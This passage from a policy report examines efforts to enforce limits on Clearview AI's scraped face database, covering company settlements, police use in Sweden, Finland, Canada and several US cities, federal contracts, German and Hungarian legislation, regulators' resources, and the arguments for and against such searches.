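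A biometric privacy law in New York could remove both obstacles, since the state's courts have power over Clearview for any claim and the company runs its business there. The state senate passed such a bill on 3 June 2026, but it had not become law when the Seventh Circuit ruled in July. The bill may matter more to people who want to sue Clearview than any law in their own state.

### Companies that could pay

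Several large companies have settled claims over face data for amounts that were small relative to their size. The percentages below for the Illinois cases and Clearview come from the district court's opinion. Those for the Texas cases are rough calculations from each company's stock market value at the time.

| Company | Claim | Sum | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Class action, Illinois law | $650 million | Under 1% |
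| Google | Class action, Illinois law | $100 million | 0.01% |
| TikTok | Class action, mainly Illinois law | $92 million | Under 1% |
| Snap | Class action, Illinois law | $35 million | Under 1% |
| Meta | State of Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | About 0.1% |
| Google | State of Texas, 2025 | $1.375 billion | Under 0.1% |
| Clearview | Class action, several laws (vacated) | $51.75 million | 23% |

Facebook's case concerned a feature that suggested whom to tag in a photograph. The feature made templates of users' faces without the written consent that Illinois requires. A judge doubted that the original offer of $550 million was enough, and the company raised it to $650 million. About 1.6 million people, more than a fifth of the class, filed claims, and each was due at least $345. Facebook could tell its users about the settlement directly, which Clearview could not do.

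The settlement also required Facebook to turn off face recognition for class members who had not opted in, and to delete their templates unless they consented. In November 2021, about nine months after the judge approved the settlement, Facebook went beyond these terms by shutting down the feature worldwide and deleting the templates of more than a billion people. No regulator or court has obtained anything comparable from Clearview.

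Texas has a law similar to BIPA, but only the state's attorney general can sue under it. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so a case over one million faces could in theory reach $25 billion. The state sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in February 2022 over the same tagging feature, and Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years. Google settled with the state in May 2025, but that settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it is impossible to say how much of the money was for faces. As far as public records show, Texas has not sued Clearview.

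These cases are good evidence that a company with money will pay when a law sets a price per person, but weaker evidence that paying changes what it does. Lawsuits were probably one of several reasons Facebook deleted its templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, and it was also under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. In 2024 Meta began using face recognition again, to detect scam advertisements that feature celebrities and to help people recover their accounts. Google paid more than $1.3 billion in Texas and said the settlement required no new changes to its products.

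Suing a rich company can still take years. Apple has been fighting an Illinois class action since 2020 over the face templates that its Photos app makes. Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that a judge let most of the case continue in September 2026. Apple does not dispute that it never asked Illinois users for written consent, but the parties are still arguing over whether the templates count as biometric data and whether Apple or the phone's owner controls them.

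These companies also differ from Clearview in more than wealth. Facebook made its templates from pictures that its own users had uploaded, and it could drop a tagging feature without losing much revenue. It could ask users for consent through their accounts, and many of them lived in Illinois, so the courts' power over it was hard to dispute. Clearview's product is the templates themselves, so a richer Clearview might have paid the claimants in full and gone on scraping.

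Plaintiffs lost the closest comparable cases against wealthy companies that had obtained faces from the open web. IBM had compiled a set of about a million photographs from the picture site Flickr, with measurements of the faces in them, to make face recognition less biased. Microsoft and Amazon each obtained a copy, and Illinois residents in the pictures sued them under BIPA. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies, because whatever they did with the photographs had not happened primarily and substantially in Illinois. Both could easily have paid damages, but they won because, unlike Clearview, they had not used the faces to run a search service with customers in the state.

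## Stopping police forces from using a banned service

A regulator can act against a police force more easily than against Clearview, because the force is in the regulator's own country, has a public budget and is legally required to answer questions. Outside the United States, staff at 88 public bodies in 24 countries had run nearly 14,000 Clearview searches by February 2020, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021), which draws on Clearview's internal data.

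Some of the officers had heard of Clearview in October 2019, when investigators from 21 countries met at Europol, the EU's police agency, to identify victims in child abuse images. Outside participants presented the service there. Swedish and Finnish officers tried it, although Europol said that it had not endorsed the tool.

### Sweden: a fine for an app nobody had approved

IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, began asking questions in February 2020 after press reports. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt brottsdatalagen* (2021), six employees of the police's national operations department and others in the southern region used Clearview between autumn 2019 and 3 March 2020. They tried to identify victims of suspected child abuse and unknown people in organised crime investigations. The police said they had used it on "a number of occasions", and the decision does not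 give the number of searches.

On 10 February 2021 IMY fined the police SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000), a quarter of the maximum. It also ordered them to train their staff, to inform, where secrecy rules allowed, the people whose pictures they had uploaded, and to do what they could to have Clearview erase the pictures.

The police appealed against the fine, arguing that only a handful of their roughly 33,000 employees had tested a free app without telling their managers, and that nobody could expect every employee to get every step right. Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm (2021), the city's administrative court, rejected the appeal that September. It held the force responsible for what its staff did at work, even though the force had neither supplied nor approved the app. The force's guidelines did not cover face recognition, and they cited a data protection act that Sweden had since repealed.

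The police also argued that a face search in a child abuse case can be strictly necessary, as the Law Enforcement Directive requires. IMY thought that a service searching unfiltered internet pictures could probably not meet that standard. The court based its ruling on the police's lack of preparation, since they had made no legal assessment beforehand and could say little about how the app handled the pictures. A force that prepared properly could therefore still make the argument.

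According to the police, the searches stopped as soon as their data protection officer sent out a warning, and never resumed. IMY pointed out that this happened only after its inquiry had begun. The fine was small, about SEK 76 per employee, and was paid by one state body to the state.

### Finland: 120 searches and one hit

In March 2021, BuzzFeed News asked Finland's National Bureau of Investigation whether its officers had used Clearview, and the next day the bureau said no. About a week later the journalists came back with a figure of some 120 searches, and the bureau found that they were right, according to *Finnish police denied, then admitted using controversial facial recognition app* (2021), by the public broadcaster Yle. The officers had left a Europol event with the impression that the system did not store searches, but Clearview's data included a count of theirs.

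A unit that fights child sexual exploitation had run the searches during a free trial in early 2020 to identify possible victims, using pictures cropped to show only faces. The police statement *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI reported to Data Protection Ombudsman*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, records one hit, which the police passed to the social authorities without opening a criminal investigation. The bureau concluded that the service did not suit its work.

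The deputy data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Police Board on 20 September 2021, as EDPB's *Finnish SA* (2021) reports. At the time, Finnish law did not let the ombudsman fine public authorities. The board had to ask Clearview to erase the pictures, and it had to notify the people in them whom it could identify. About 120 searches had produced one hit, so the board probably could not identify most of them.

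### Canada: 78 uses and 521 searches

In Canada the regulator could compare what a police force told it with Clearview's log. In January 2020 Charlie Angus, a member of parliament, complained that the RCMP might be using Clearview. On 29 January the force told the federal privacy commissioner's office that it had not used the service. After Clearview's customer list leaked a few weeks later, the force admitted that it had. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) counts 19 RCMP accounts across five divisions, with two accounts paid and 17 on free trials.

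In May 2020 the RCMP reported 78 uses. It had tried to identify victims in 19 of them and looked for suspects on the run in 14, and the other 45 were tests. But Clearview's log showed 521 searches. The RCMP explained that one use could involve several searches, for example when specialists tried pictures of the same child at different ages.

That explanation fits the 33 searches made from the victim identification accounts, fewer than two per reported use, but not the 488 made from the other accounts, more than eight for each of the remaining 59 reported uses. The commissioner's office concluded that the force had not accounted for about 85 percent of its searches.

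The office found that the RCMP had broken the federal Privacy Act, because a government body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. This reasoning would apply to any supplier of scraped data. The RCMP rejected this reasoning, saying that it had relied on Clearview's assurance that the pictures were public and that it lacked the expertise to check whether suppliers obey privacy law.

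The RCMP nevertheless accepted the recommendations, which gave it 12 months to train staff and set up a system for vetting new sources of personal information. It had already created a unit to examine new investigative technology. But when the commissioner's office asked it to stop using Clearview during the investigation, the force said it would continue in child exploitation cases and emergencies, and it stopped in July 2020 because Clearview left Canada.

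### The Dutch warning

When the Dutch data protection authority announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, its chair, Wolfsen, said that Dutch organisations using the service could expect "hefty fines" (Privacy Laws & Business, *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*). According to DutchNews.nl (2024), he accepted police face searches in exceptional cases but said that a commercial business should not run them. He pointed to the Dutch police's own database, which operates under strict conditions and his authority's supervision.

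The published accounts do not name any Dutch users or give the number of searches or officers. Clearview said it had no customers in the EU, so there may have been no users for the warning to deter. No fine against a Dutch user had become public by early December 2026.

The sanctions in Sweden, Finland and Canada did not end police use of Clearview, because the searches had stopped at least 11 months before each decision. The inquiries may have done more to end it, at least in Sweden. Pursuing the police was still much quicker than pursuing Clearview. The Swedish fine survived its appeal in under eight months, while Clearview's appeal against its British fine has lasted more than four years.

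### American bans and the force next door

Some US cities and a few states ban police face searches, while federal agencies use Clearview lawfully. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for a ban, according to a trade group cited in a *Washington Post* investigation (MacMillan, 2024). A city's ban binds its own departments, but its police exchange information every day with forces that have no ban.

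In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its departments from using face recognition. They may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, 2019). This covers face recognition results from other agencies, but police officers asked other agencies for such results anyway.

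In 2023 the police disclosed five such requests to the city's board of supervisors in the annual report that the ordinance requires. Two officers had asked a regional intelligence centre for help with robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021, and one of them had also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. No search produced a match. The department acknowledged that the requests broke the ordinance, but it faced no consequences from the city and would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted breaches.

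Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, obtained documents about the requests in 2021 and sued the city in July 2024, claiming that the breaches were more widespread than the police admitted. San Francisco's ordinance allows such suits only if the city fails to correct a violation within 30 days of being told about it, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). A search from 2020 cannot be undone, so the city can argue that it corrected the violation by stopping.

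San Francisco's mayor signed a weaker version of the ordinance in early 2024, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and 48 Hills reported in October 2025 on a proposal to weaken it further. The digital rights group EFF wants the ordinance to keep the right to sue, because oversight officials rarely have the resources to enforce the law alone.

Austin's council also tried to prevent this workaround. Its 2020 resolution bars city employees from using face recognition or "information obtained" from it, except in an emergency approved by the city manager. Even so, Austin officers received the results of at least 13 face searches from police in the suburb of Leander, who had a Clearview account. Emails show that Austin officers asked for at least six of these searches between May 2022 and January 2024. One Leander officer, known among Austin detectives as someone who could help, ran most of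 the searches.

Some of the searches appear to have produced matches, and one man whose pictures were in the results was later charged with aggravated assault. *The Washington Post* uncovered the exchange through public records requests and confidential sources. Austin's police department said that nobody had authorised the searches and that it had begun a review. No penalty had become public by early December 2026. City of Austin (2026), a council paper from February, proposed broader rules on surveillance technology that would cover face recognition.

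BuzzFeed News found in Clearview's data that police officers in Alameda, California, kept using the service until at least February 2020, even though the city council had voted for a ban in December 2019. The journalists' questions prompted the city to investigate.

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed face recognition only in searches for particular suspects in serious crimes and required reports to the city council. From early 2023, a nonprofit called Project NOLA ran live face recognition on its own cameras and alerted officers when the software spotted a wanted person. *The Washington Post* revealed this in May 2025. The police superintendent had paused the alerts the month before, and no penalty for any officer became public.

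The New York police department set its own limits on face recognition. By February 2020, more than 40 of its employees had run over 11,000 Clearview searches, more than at any other agency in the data. After BuzzFeed News reported on the searches, the department adopted a policy that March restricting most comparisons to police photographs. In 2025 the local news site The City reported that a fire marshal had used Clearview to help the police identify a student protester. A judge had dismissed the student's case by the time of the report.

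### How officers broke the rules unnoticed

Clearview's free trials bypassed police managers. In 2019, officers in Florida received a message promising that the app took one minute to install. Officials at 34 American public bodies told BuzzFeed News that they had found staff using it without approval. Another 69 at first denied any use, then discovered it.

By the end, 210 bodies still denied it. If the 69 were not among them, about a quarter of the initial denials were wrong. The share could be higher, since some of the 210 may not have searched thoroughly. The police in Chula Vista, California, had been certain that officers could not sign up by themselves. After a search proved otherwise, a captain told the journalists that without their inquiry "we never would have known about it".

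Police in other countries made similar denials. The Australian Federal Police first denied and then admitted a trial, according to iTnews' *AFP admits to trialling controversial facial recognition tool Clearview AI*. iTnews' *Victoria Police admits officers trialled Clearview AI facial recognition tool* reported that police in the state of Victoria made no admission until an IT consultant obtained documents through a freedom of information request, and then admitted that at least five officers had signed up. The managers who denied that officers had used the tool may have believed what they said, because they had no record to consult.

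Some bans let police use face recognition results that others produce. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still receive such results. Pittsburgh's ban exempts technology run by another government body. In Madison, Wisconsin, a police spokesman said officers could use results supplied by businesses. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, said officers there could too, but an ACLU lawyer replied that the city's law forbids spending even staff time on face recognition.

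The bans also rarely penalize individual officers. They restrict the city or its departments, so a detective who emails a colleague in the next town to request a search risks only internal discipline, and the detective's own department decides whether to impose it. Sweden, too, fined the police force rather than the employees who had downloaded the app.

A search also leaves little trace in the case file. Miami police identified protesters with Clearview, but their arrest reports mentioned only "investigative means". In 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a counterpart in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in reports or keep them vague, and the counterpart replied that a general phrase was enough. Prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about a search, because the authorities treat the result as a lead and do not present it in court.

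### The answers police give

Police forces usually reply that a few individuals acted without permission. That is often true, but a force that says so also admits it did not know what its staff were doing, and the Swedish court treated the reply as such an admission.

Police also point to the crimes they are trying to solve. Officers in Sweden, Finland, Canada and Australia cited child abuse, and the RCMP said it had used Clearview in 15 such cases and rescued two children. Those rescues are a serious argument for allowing some searches, but they don't explain the rest, since victim identification accounted for about 6 percent of the RCMP's searches. Raleigh's police department in North Carolina told BuzzFeed News that its searches were "fairly narrow in their scope" and mostly concerned crimes such as human trafficking and shootings. Nobody outside the department can check such a claim without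 a log of the searches.

Police can also answer that they did not ask for the result. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun, and the regional intelligence centre sent back a name from a face search. The police said that several officers had already recognised him. Mike Sena, the centre's director, said his staff could not withhold a lead about a murder suspect. His position is reasonable for an agency with no ban of its own, but it means that a city cannot enforce its ban on the search itself, only on its officers' receipt of the result.

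Chesa Boudin, then San Francisco's district attorney, later said that the police commonly sent out such pictures for others to run the search. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Neither side could settle the dispute from the public record. According to EFF, the city's public records appeals body found that the department had failed to respond properly to requests for documents about face recognition and the intelligence centre.

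### What a checkable rule contains

Outsiders can check whether police follow a rule only if each search is recorded. The record should show who searched, when, for which case, with which picture, and what came back. Clearview already keeps much of this, and by early 2020 it had logged nearly 500,000 searches, according to BuzzFeed News. A city could allow a contract or trial only if the company sends its log to an auditor. The Canadian investigation shows why the force's own count is not enough.

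Clearview tightened its controls after March 2020. It began requiring a superior's approval for trials and an administrator to monitor use, and later required a case number for each search. But Reason (2021) observed that these controls work only if police leaders know that their officers use the service and monitor the searches. Clearview also prohibits customers from sharing access outside their agency, but the Leander officer still pasted results into emails.

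A 2021 Utah bill banned state agencies from accepting free trials, and required each search to have a written request and to involve a felony or a threat to life. California's justice department blocked Clearview's website on its employees' devices. Blocking costs almost nothing, but it does not stop officers from using the service on their private phones.

A police force needs a separate record of the results it gets from other agencies. It could require every officer who receives such a name to note how the sender found it, and refuse leads that come without an explanation. An auditor could then compare those notes with the other agency's search log. In Austin, searching email accounts for the word "facial" would probably have found several of the requests to other agencies years earlier.

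Defence lawyers have a strong reason to look into face searches. If a search is disclosed to them, they can ask which other candidates the software returned and whether the police broke a local ban. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the software that had led police to him. However, disclosure to defendants covers only searches that end in a charge, and it would not have revealed any of San Francisco's five reported requests.

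Excluding the evidence would take away the benefit of breaking the rule. An Austin detective who expected a judge to throw out the identification would have little reason to email Leander. But a guilty person may go free because of an officer's mistake. Police could also avoid exclusion by saying, as they did in San Francisco, that they had recognised the suspect independently. Exclusion therefore depends on using the log to check whether the search came before the recognition.

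The best recent evidence comes from Detroit, which restricts face searches but does not ban them. After a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, the city agreed in 2024 that police would not arrest anyone based on a face search result alone, or go straight from one to a photo lineup. The department reports its searches to a civilian oversight board. It ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

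The decline began before the settlement, and lawsuits and bad publicity probably contributed to it. The rules may also have discouraged some useful searches, though only one of the nine run in 2025 produced a lead. Detroit's figures are easier to verify than most, because the department has spent nothing on face recognition since 2022 and can use the Michigan State Police's system. If all nine searches ran on that system, an auditor could compare the city's count with the state's log.

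## Whether governments want the ban enforced

Clearview's fines remain unpaid and the faces undeleted partly because the company has no assets in Europe and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. The governments that would have to press for enforcement also have a political reason not to, because their own police and security agencies want to search scraped databases. The American government buys Clearview's service, and Germany's federal police want permission to use services like PimEyes.

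### American agencies as customers

The United States has no federal law against scraping faces, so its agencies break no federal ban when they pay for searches. The Illinois settlement does not bind them either.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) paid Clearview $224,000 in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. By September 2024, ICE had issued a purchase order with a ceiling of about $1.1 million, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. In September 2025 it signed a contract for $3.75 million in the first year, with an optional second year that would bring the total to $9.225 million. ICE invited no competing offers because it considered Clearview the only possible supplier. The first-year price is nearly 17 times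 the 2020 payment and falls within the range of estimates for Clearview's entire 2023 revenue, $1 million to $5 million.

ICE's purposes for using Clearview have widened as the contracts have grown. In 2020 Clearview's chief executive said that ICE used the service in its child exploitation unit and in ongoing criminal investigations. The 2025 contract covers child sexual exploitation and also assaults on law enforcement officers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. Contract language in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* is broader still, mentioning "a broad range of investigations".

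Two Border Patrol sectors of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought year-long Clearview AI contracts worth $45,000 in total in 2025, according to Poulson's *Clearview AI receives first direct contracts with U.S. Border Patrol*. In February 2026 CBP moved to buy 15 licences for intelligence staff at its National Targeting Center, for a reported $225,000. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*, dates the signing to 11 February. But according to the official notice, as copied in SamSearch's *Facial Recognition Software Licenses* (2026), CBP only intended to negotiate with Clearview, and other companies had until 17 February to respond. CBP expected the work to begin in September.

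CBP wants the licences for "tactical targeting" and for analysing networks of people, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a smaller customer, sought six accounts for missing-person investigations, a purpose that few people would object to. Its own records show that it had been using Clearview for months before it published the notice seeking the accounts (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*).

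CBP says it takes no enforcement action based solely on a lead from Clearview. The agency piloted the software in 2025 and had to tune it to reduce misidentifications. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* found it unclear whether CBP had completed the privacy reviews required for a tool of this scale. According to Cushing and Masnick's *Clearview stories*, a leaked list of ICE surveillance tools, apparently from 2024, states that staff get access to Clearview "under specific circumstances" but does not explain which.

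Some lawmakers want to end these purchases. In February 2026 three Democratic senators and one Democratic House member introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban both agencies from using face recognition and make them delete the data they have collected with it. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time.

### What the contracts mean for European requests

Italy and, reportedly, France have asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for help against Clearview, which supplies another US agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Before the FTC assists a foreign agency, the US SAFE WEB Act requires it to consider whether doing so would harm the public interest of the United States. If the FTC wanted to refuse, it could cite Clearview's ICE contract.

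The FTC's leaders have also been hostile to European digital rules. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned American technology companies that they might break US law if they weakened Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign governments. His letter concerned encryption and content moderation, not face recognition, but a European order to remove pictures from a database used by American police would be easy to present as the same kind of interference.

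The CBP purchase adds a more practical difficulty, because border officers want to identify arriving passengers, many of whom are European. Ordinary American police could do without most European faces, but if Clearview removed them, CBP would lose part of what it is paying for. Kozlowskyj expects the gap between American rules and those of allied countries to grow.

None of this proves that the contracts have blocked any request. Delivering a letter to Clearview would take the FTC little effort and would not interrupt any searches. The commission has also acted against face recognition. It made Everalbum delete its models and, in 2023, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. But both cases came under earlier leadership, and neither company supplied the government with searches.

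The rule against enforcing foreign penalties is much older than ICE's contracts with Clearview and would exist without them. Political will matters more for a remedy, because only a government can negotiate a treaty on collecting fines. An administration whose agencies rely on Clearview has little reason to propose one.

### Germany: forbidding the database and wanting the search

German politicians are debating two separate powers. The reform of the Federal Police Act allows one of them, live face recognition. After a mishap with the vote in July 2026, the Bundestag voted again on 25 September (Hausding, 2026, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*). This time the governing parties had an absolute majority of all members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, also agreed, according to *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* on the news site inFranken.de.

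The other power, matching faces against pictures on the internet, had not got as far. An earlier government proposed it in 2024 after several terrorist attacks, but the Bundesrat blocked it and the coalition then collapsed. The current government presented new bills on 29 April 2026, according to a Bundestag paper. They would give the power to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the Federal Police and criminal investigators generally, and would let the migration office use it to identify asylum seekers. The Bundestag first debated the bills in July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026), and its interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September.

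At that hearing the BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, praised the bill for not tying police to a particular technology. She said police could use outside providers such as PimEyes and would then not need to collect and store public pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Link did not mention that these providers collect their pictures in breach of the same law, as Köver (2026) points out in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, so the BKA would be paying a company that breaks the ban.

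Link's argument is probably too optimistic even for the BKA. The AI Act also bans the use of a system that expands a face database through untargeted scraping, and a court could well count searching such a service as use. Police would also have to show strict necessity under the Law Enforcement Directive. Canada's privacy commissioner rejected a similar arrangement between the RCMP and Clearview because Clearview had obtained the pictures unlawfully. That finding doesn't bind German courts, but they could reason the same way.

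The AlgorithmWatch report and the Bundestag's research service both endorse the objection that face search needs a banned kind of database. Supporters rarely answer it and argue instead that the search is needed. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig says that the bills only speed up what investigators may already do by hand, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. A detective may look through a suspect's friends on Instagram, but nobody would examine millions of uninvolved people by hand, so the speed makes it a different kind of search. PimEyes advertised 900 million faces in 2020, and an officer comparing one face per second, day and night, would need more than 28 years to get through them.

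Other supporters make a narrower case. The deputy head of a police union, Alexander Poitz, told the committee that the bill separates public data from private communication and allows searches only for a specific reason. The detectives' association BDK supports face search on social media but rejects face recognition in public places, according to Lobbyregister's *Biometrische Abgleiche mit Bilddaten aus dem Internet sollen ermöglicht werden* (2026). The AI Act, by contrast, allows live recognition in some cases but makes no exception for police who scrape faces indiscriminately.

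Opposition is broad outside the police. Almost all the experts at the hearing who did not represent police agencies wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the plans. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the federal university for public administration, disputed the government's claim that the Constitutional Court's rulings on video surveillance and number plate scanning justify face search. Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), the German computer scientists' society, had opposed an earlier draft and named Clearview and PimEyes as tools that police might use. An alliance of 14 organisations made the same objection, according to heise online's *Digital dragnet search*. Baack (2026) reports in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* that more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against the bills by the first debate.

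GFF (2026), a Berlin group that brings civil rights cases, noticed that the draft bills would let private providers abroad do the matching. This is the bills' most direct conflict with enforcement. The Hamburg data protection authority concluded in November 2025 that PimEyes was unlawful, but it could not find a way to act against the company and gave up. If the bills pass unchanged, federal police could become a PimEyes customer.

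Such a contract could make it easier to collect fines from PimEyes, because a German agency would owe the company money, and an authority that had fined it could try to seize the payments. The police would then have to justify buying from a company whose income the state was seizing.

Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), for AlgorithmWatch, recommend withdrawing the drafts and banning biometric mass identification by public and private bodies. Another Bundestag paper called for closing the gaps in the AI Act during the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, but EU lawmakers left the scraping ban unchanged. Several German states are expanding their own police powers, and Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, sees a wave of laws that turn the internet into a police database.

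### Hungary and the national security exclusion

Hungary shows that a government can challenge limits on face recognition without using scraped pictures. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that violate the country's law against showing homosexuality to minors, targeting the annual Budapest Pride march. Participants in a banned assembly risk a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police may use face recognition to identify them. The legislation also extended this use to petty offences in general.

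Hungarian police compare a picture with official photographs the state already holds, such as those on identity cards. The AI Act's scraping ban therefore does not apply, and the dispute concerns the limit on live identification. Attending a banned march is not one of the 16 serious crimes for which police may use live systems. But if officers photograph the crowd and search for matches days later, the search is no longer live. The stricter rules for searches of recorded images might cover this, but they do not apply until December 2027.

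Civil rights groups argued that the Hungarian system could return results quickly enough to count as live. The European Commission said it was assessing the legislation against the AI Act, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Hungary to let the march go ahead. The Commission had taken no legal action over the face recognition powers when the march took place on 28 June 2025. Fines for breaking the Act's bans did not become available until five weeks later, and Hungary's own authorities would have had to impose them. The Commission could only have sued the Hungarian state, which usually takes years.

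At least 100,000 people marched, and the police later said they would not take action against participants. The size of the crowd protected people better than the AI Act did. The threat of identification may still have kept some people away, though there is no way to know how many.

Governments have a broader exemption from the AI Act, which does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Some exclusion was inevitable because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. France was among the governments that pressed hardest for a wide exclusion, according to negotiating documents obtained by the journalists' group Investigate Europe.

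The AI Act's national security exclusion is narrower than its name suggests. It stops applying when an intelligence service shares its system with the police. The EU's Court of Justice also decided in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. It described threats to national security as those that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. A Pride march or a bank fraud does not meet that description. The same year, the court held that EU privacy law still covers telecoms companies when they hand data to security agencies. By that reasoning, a scraper that sold only to intelligence services would escape the AI Act but could still fall under the GDPR.

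Checking whether a government respects these limits is hard because an intelligence service does not publish which face search it uses or who else has a password. A regulator that suspects shared use would need evidence from inside the service, which the service can withhold as secret.

### What regulators can afford

Regulators also have less money than police. The Bundesnetzagentur has funding for about 40 people for its new AI Act work, while the BKA employs around 9,000. The French CNIL had roughly 300 staff in 2024 and received 17,772 complaints that year, or about 59 per employee, including those who never handle complaints. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff of data protection authorities in all member states for its 2024 report *GDPR in Practice*, and many described shortages of people and money. noyb calculated from official statistics that only about 1.3 percent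 of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine.

Britain's regulator is larger, with about 1,000 staff, and has pursued its Clearview case through three levels of court. Australia's regulator decided in 2024 that its Clearview case did not justify spending more money.

An authority of the CNIL's size can afford a single case. Two lawyers working only on Clearview for four years, at €90,000 a year each, would cost €720,000 and make up less than 1 percent of the staff. But authorities usually pass fines to the treasury, so even collecting a €20 million fine would not fund the next case. Managers who must choose between Clearview and a few hundred complaints against local companies, most of which will answer their letters, have good reason to choose the complaints.

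Governments set these budgets, so the shortage of money is partly a political choice. But it is weak evidence that governments want to protect face search, because the same shortages affect cases about hospitals, landlords and advertising, in which the police have no interest.

### The case for searching scraped faces

Investigators of child abuse have the strongest argument for searching faces scraped from the web. They often have a picture of a child whom nobody has reported missing. Police mugshot databases do not help, since children are generally not in them. Interpol's database of abuse images can link pictures of the same child, but it does not contain the child's name. A search of the open web may find the child's face on a school website or in the background of a relative's holiday photograph.

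The US Department of Homeland Security used Clearview in a large operation with the British authorities. The two countries' investigators scanned 4.3 million images and videos from American investigations and Interpol's database, and identified hundreds of children and abusers in years-old cases, according to IAPP's *DHS employed Clearview AI to combat child exploitation*. A year earlier, the British privacy regulator had ordered Clearview to delete the faces of UK residents. Nothing suggests that the British investigators ran Clearview searches themselves, but British police benefited from an operation that used a service their country's regulator considered unlawful.

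These figures come from the agencies and do not separate Clearview's contribution from that of other methods, such as recognising a hotel room or tracing a username. Nobody has published how many of the children police would have found anyway. But even if only a small share of the several hundred were found because of Clearview, that would be a serious benefit. A lawful tool could not easily replace it, because targeted scraping works only when police already know something about the person, and in these cases they have only the face.

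Other uses have less evidence behind them. Miami's assistant police chief said in 2023 that his team ran about 450 searches a year and that Clearview had helped solve several murders. In Florida, defence lawyers used the service to find a witness, and prosecutors then dropped vehicular homicide charges against their client. People accused of crimes can therefore benefit from a large database too, although Clearview sells mainly to police.

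Ukraine began using Clearview for free in March 2022 to identify Russian soldiers and the dead. Clearview said its collection included more than 2 billion pictures from VKontakte, the Russian social network. *The Washington Post* reported that April that Ukrainian officials had run over 8,600 searches in the first 50 days of the war, and that volunteers had informed the families of 582 dead Russians. A government at war has few other ways to identify enemy dead when the enemy won't name them. Nobody outside Ukraine has checked how many of the identifications were right, and injuries make faces harder to match. A wrong match could lead volunteers to tell a family that a living son was dead. Some messages to families also included photographs of the bodies, which served to frighten Russians as well as inform them.

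The wartime use is weak evidence on whether the EU ban is too strict, because the AI Act excludes military systems. Child abuse investigations are the harder test, since the scraping ban has no exception for them. A law could limit searches to a small specialist unit and require a judge's approval for each one, which would prevent most of the misuse. But it could not shrink the database, which has to contain everybody's children if investigators are to identify an unknown child.

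### The case against

In March 2026 American news outlets reported that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had arrested the wrong woman for bank fraud. The suspect had used a fake military identity card, and a Clearview search matched the suspect to a woman in Tennessee. Police had her extradited, though she had never been to North Dakota. Records showed she was shopping in Tennessee at the time of the crime.

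In Fargo, the woman's location should have made the police more cautious, and checking her whereabouts would have cleared her before the arrest. A search of local mugshots can only return people with some connection to the area, while a search of 70 billion pictures can return anyone who looks similar, wherever they live. If the culprit had no pictures in the collection in one out of ten of Miami's 450 searches a year, the software would put the wrong person at the top of the list 45 times, and an officer would have to notice the mistake each time.

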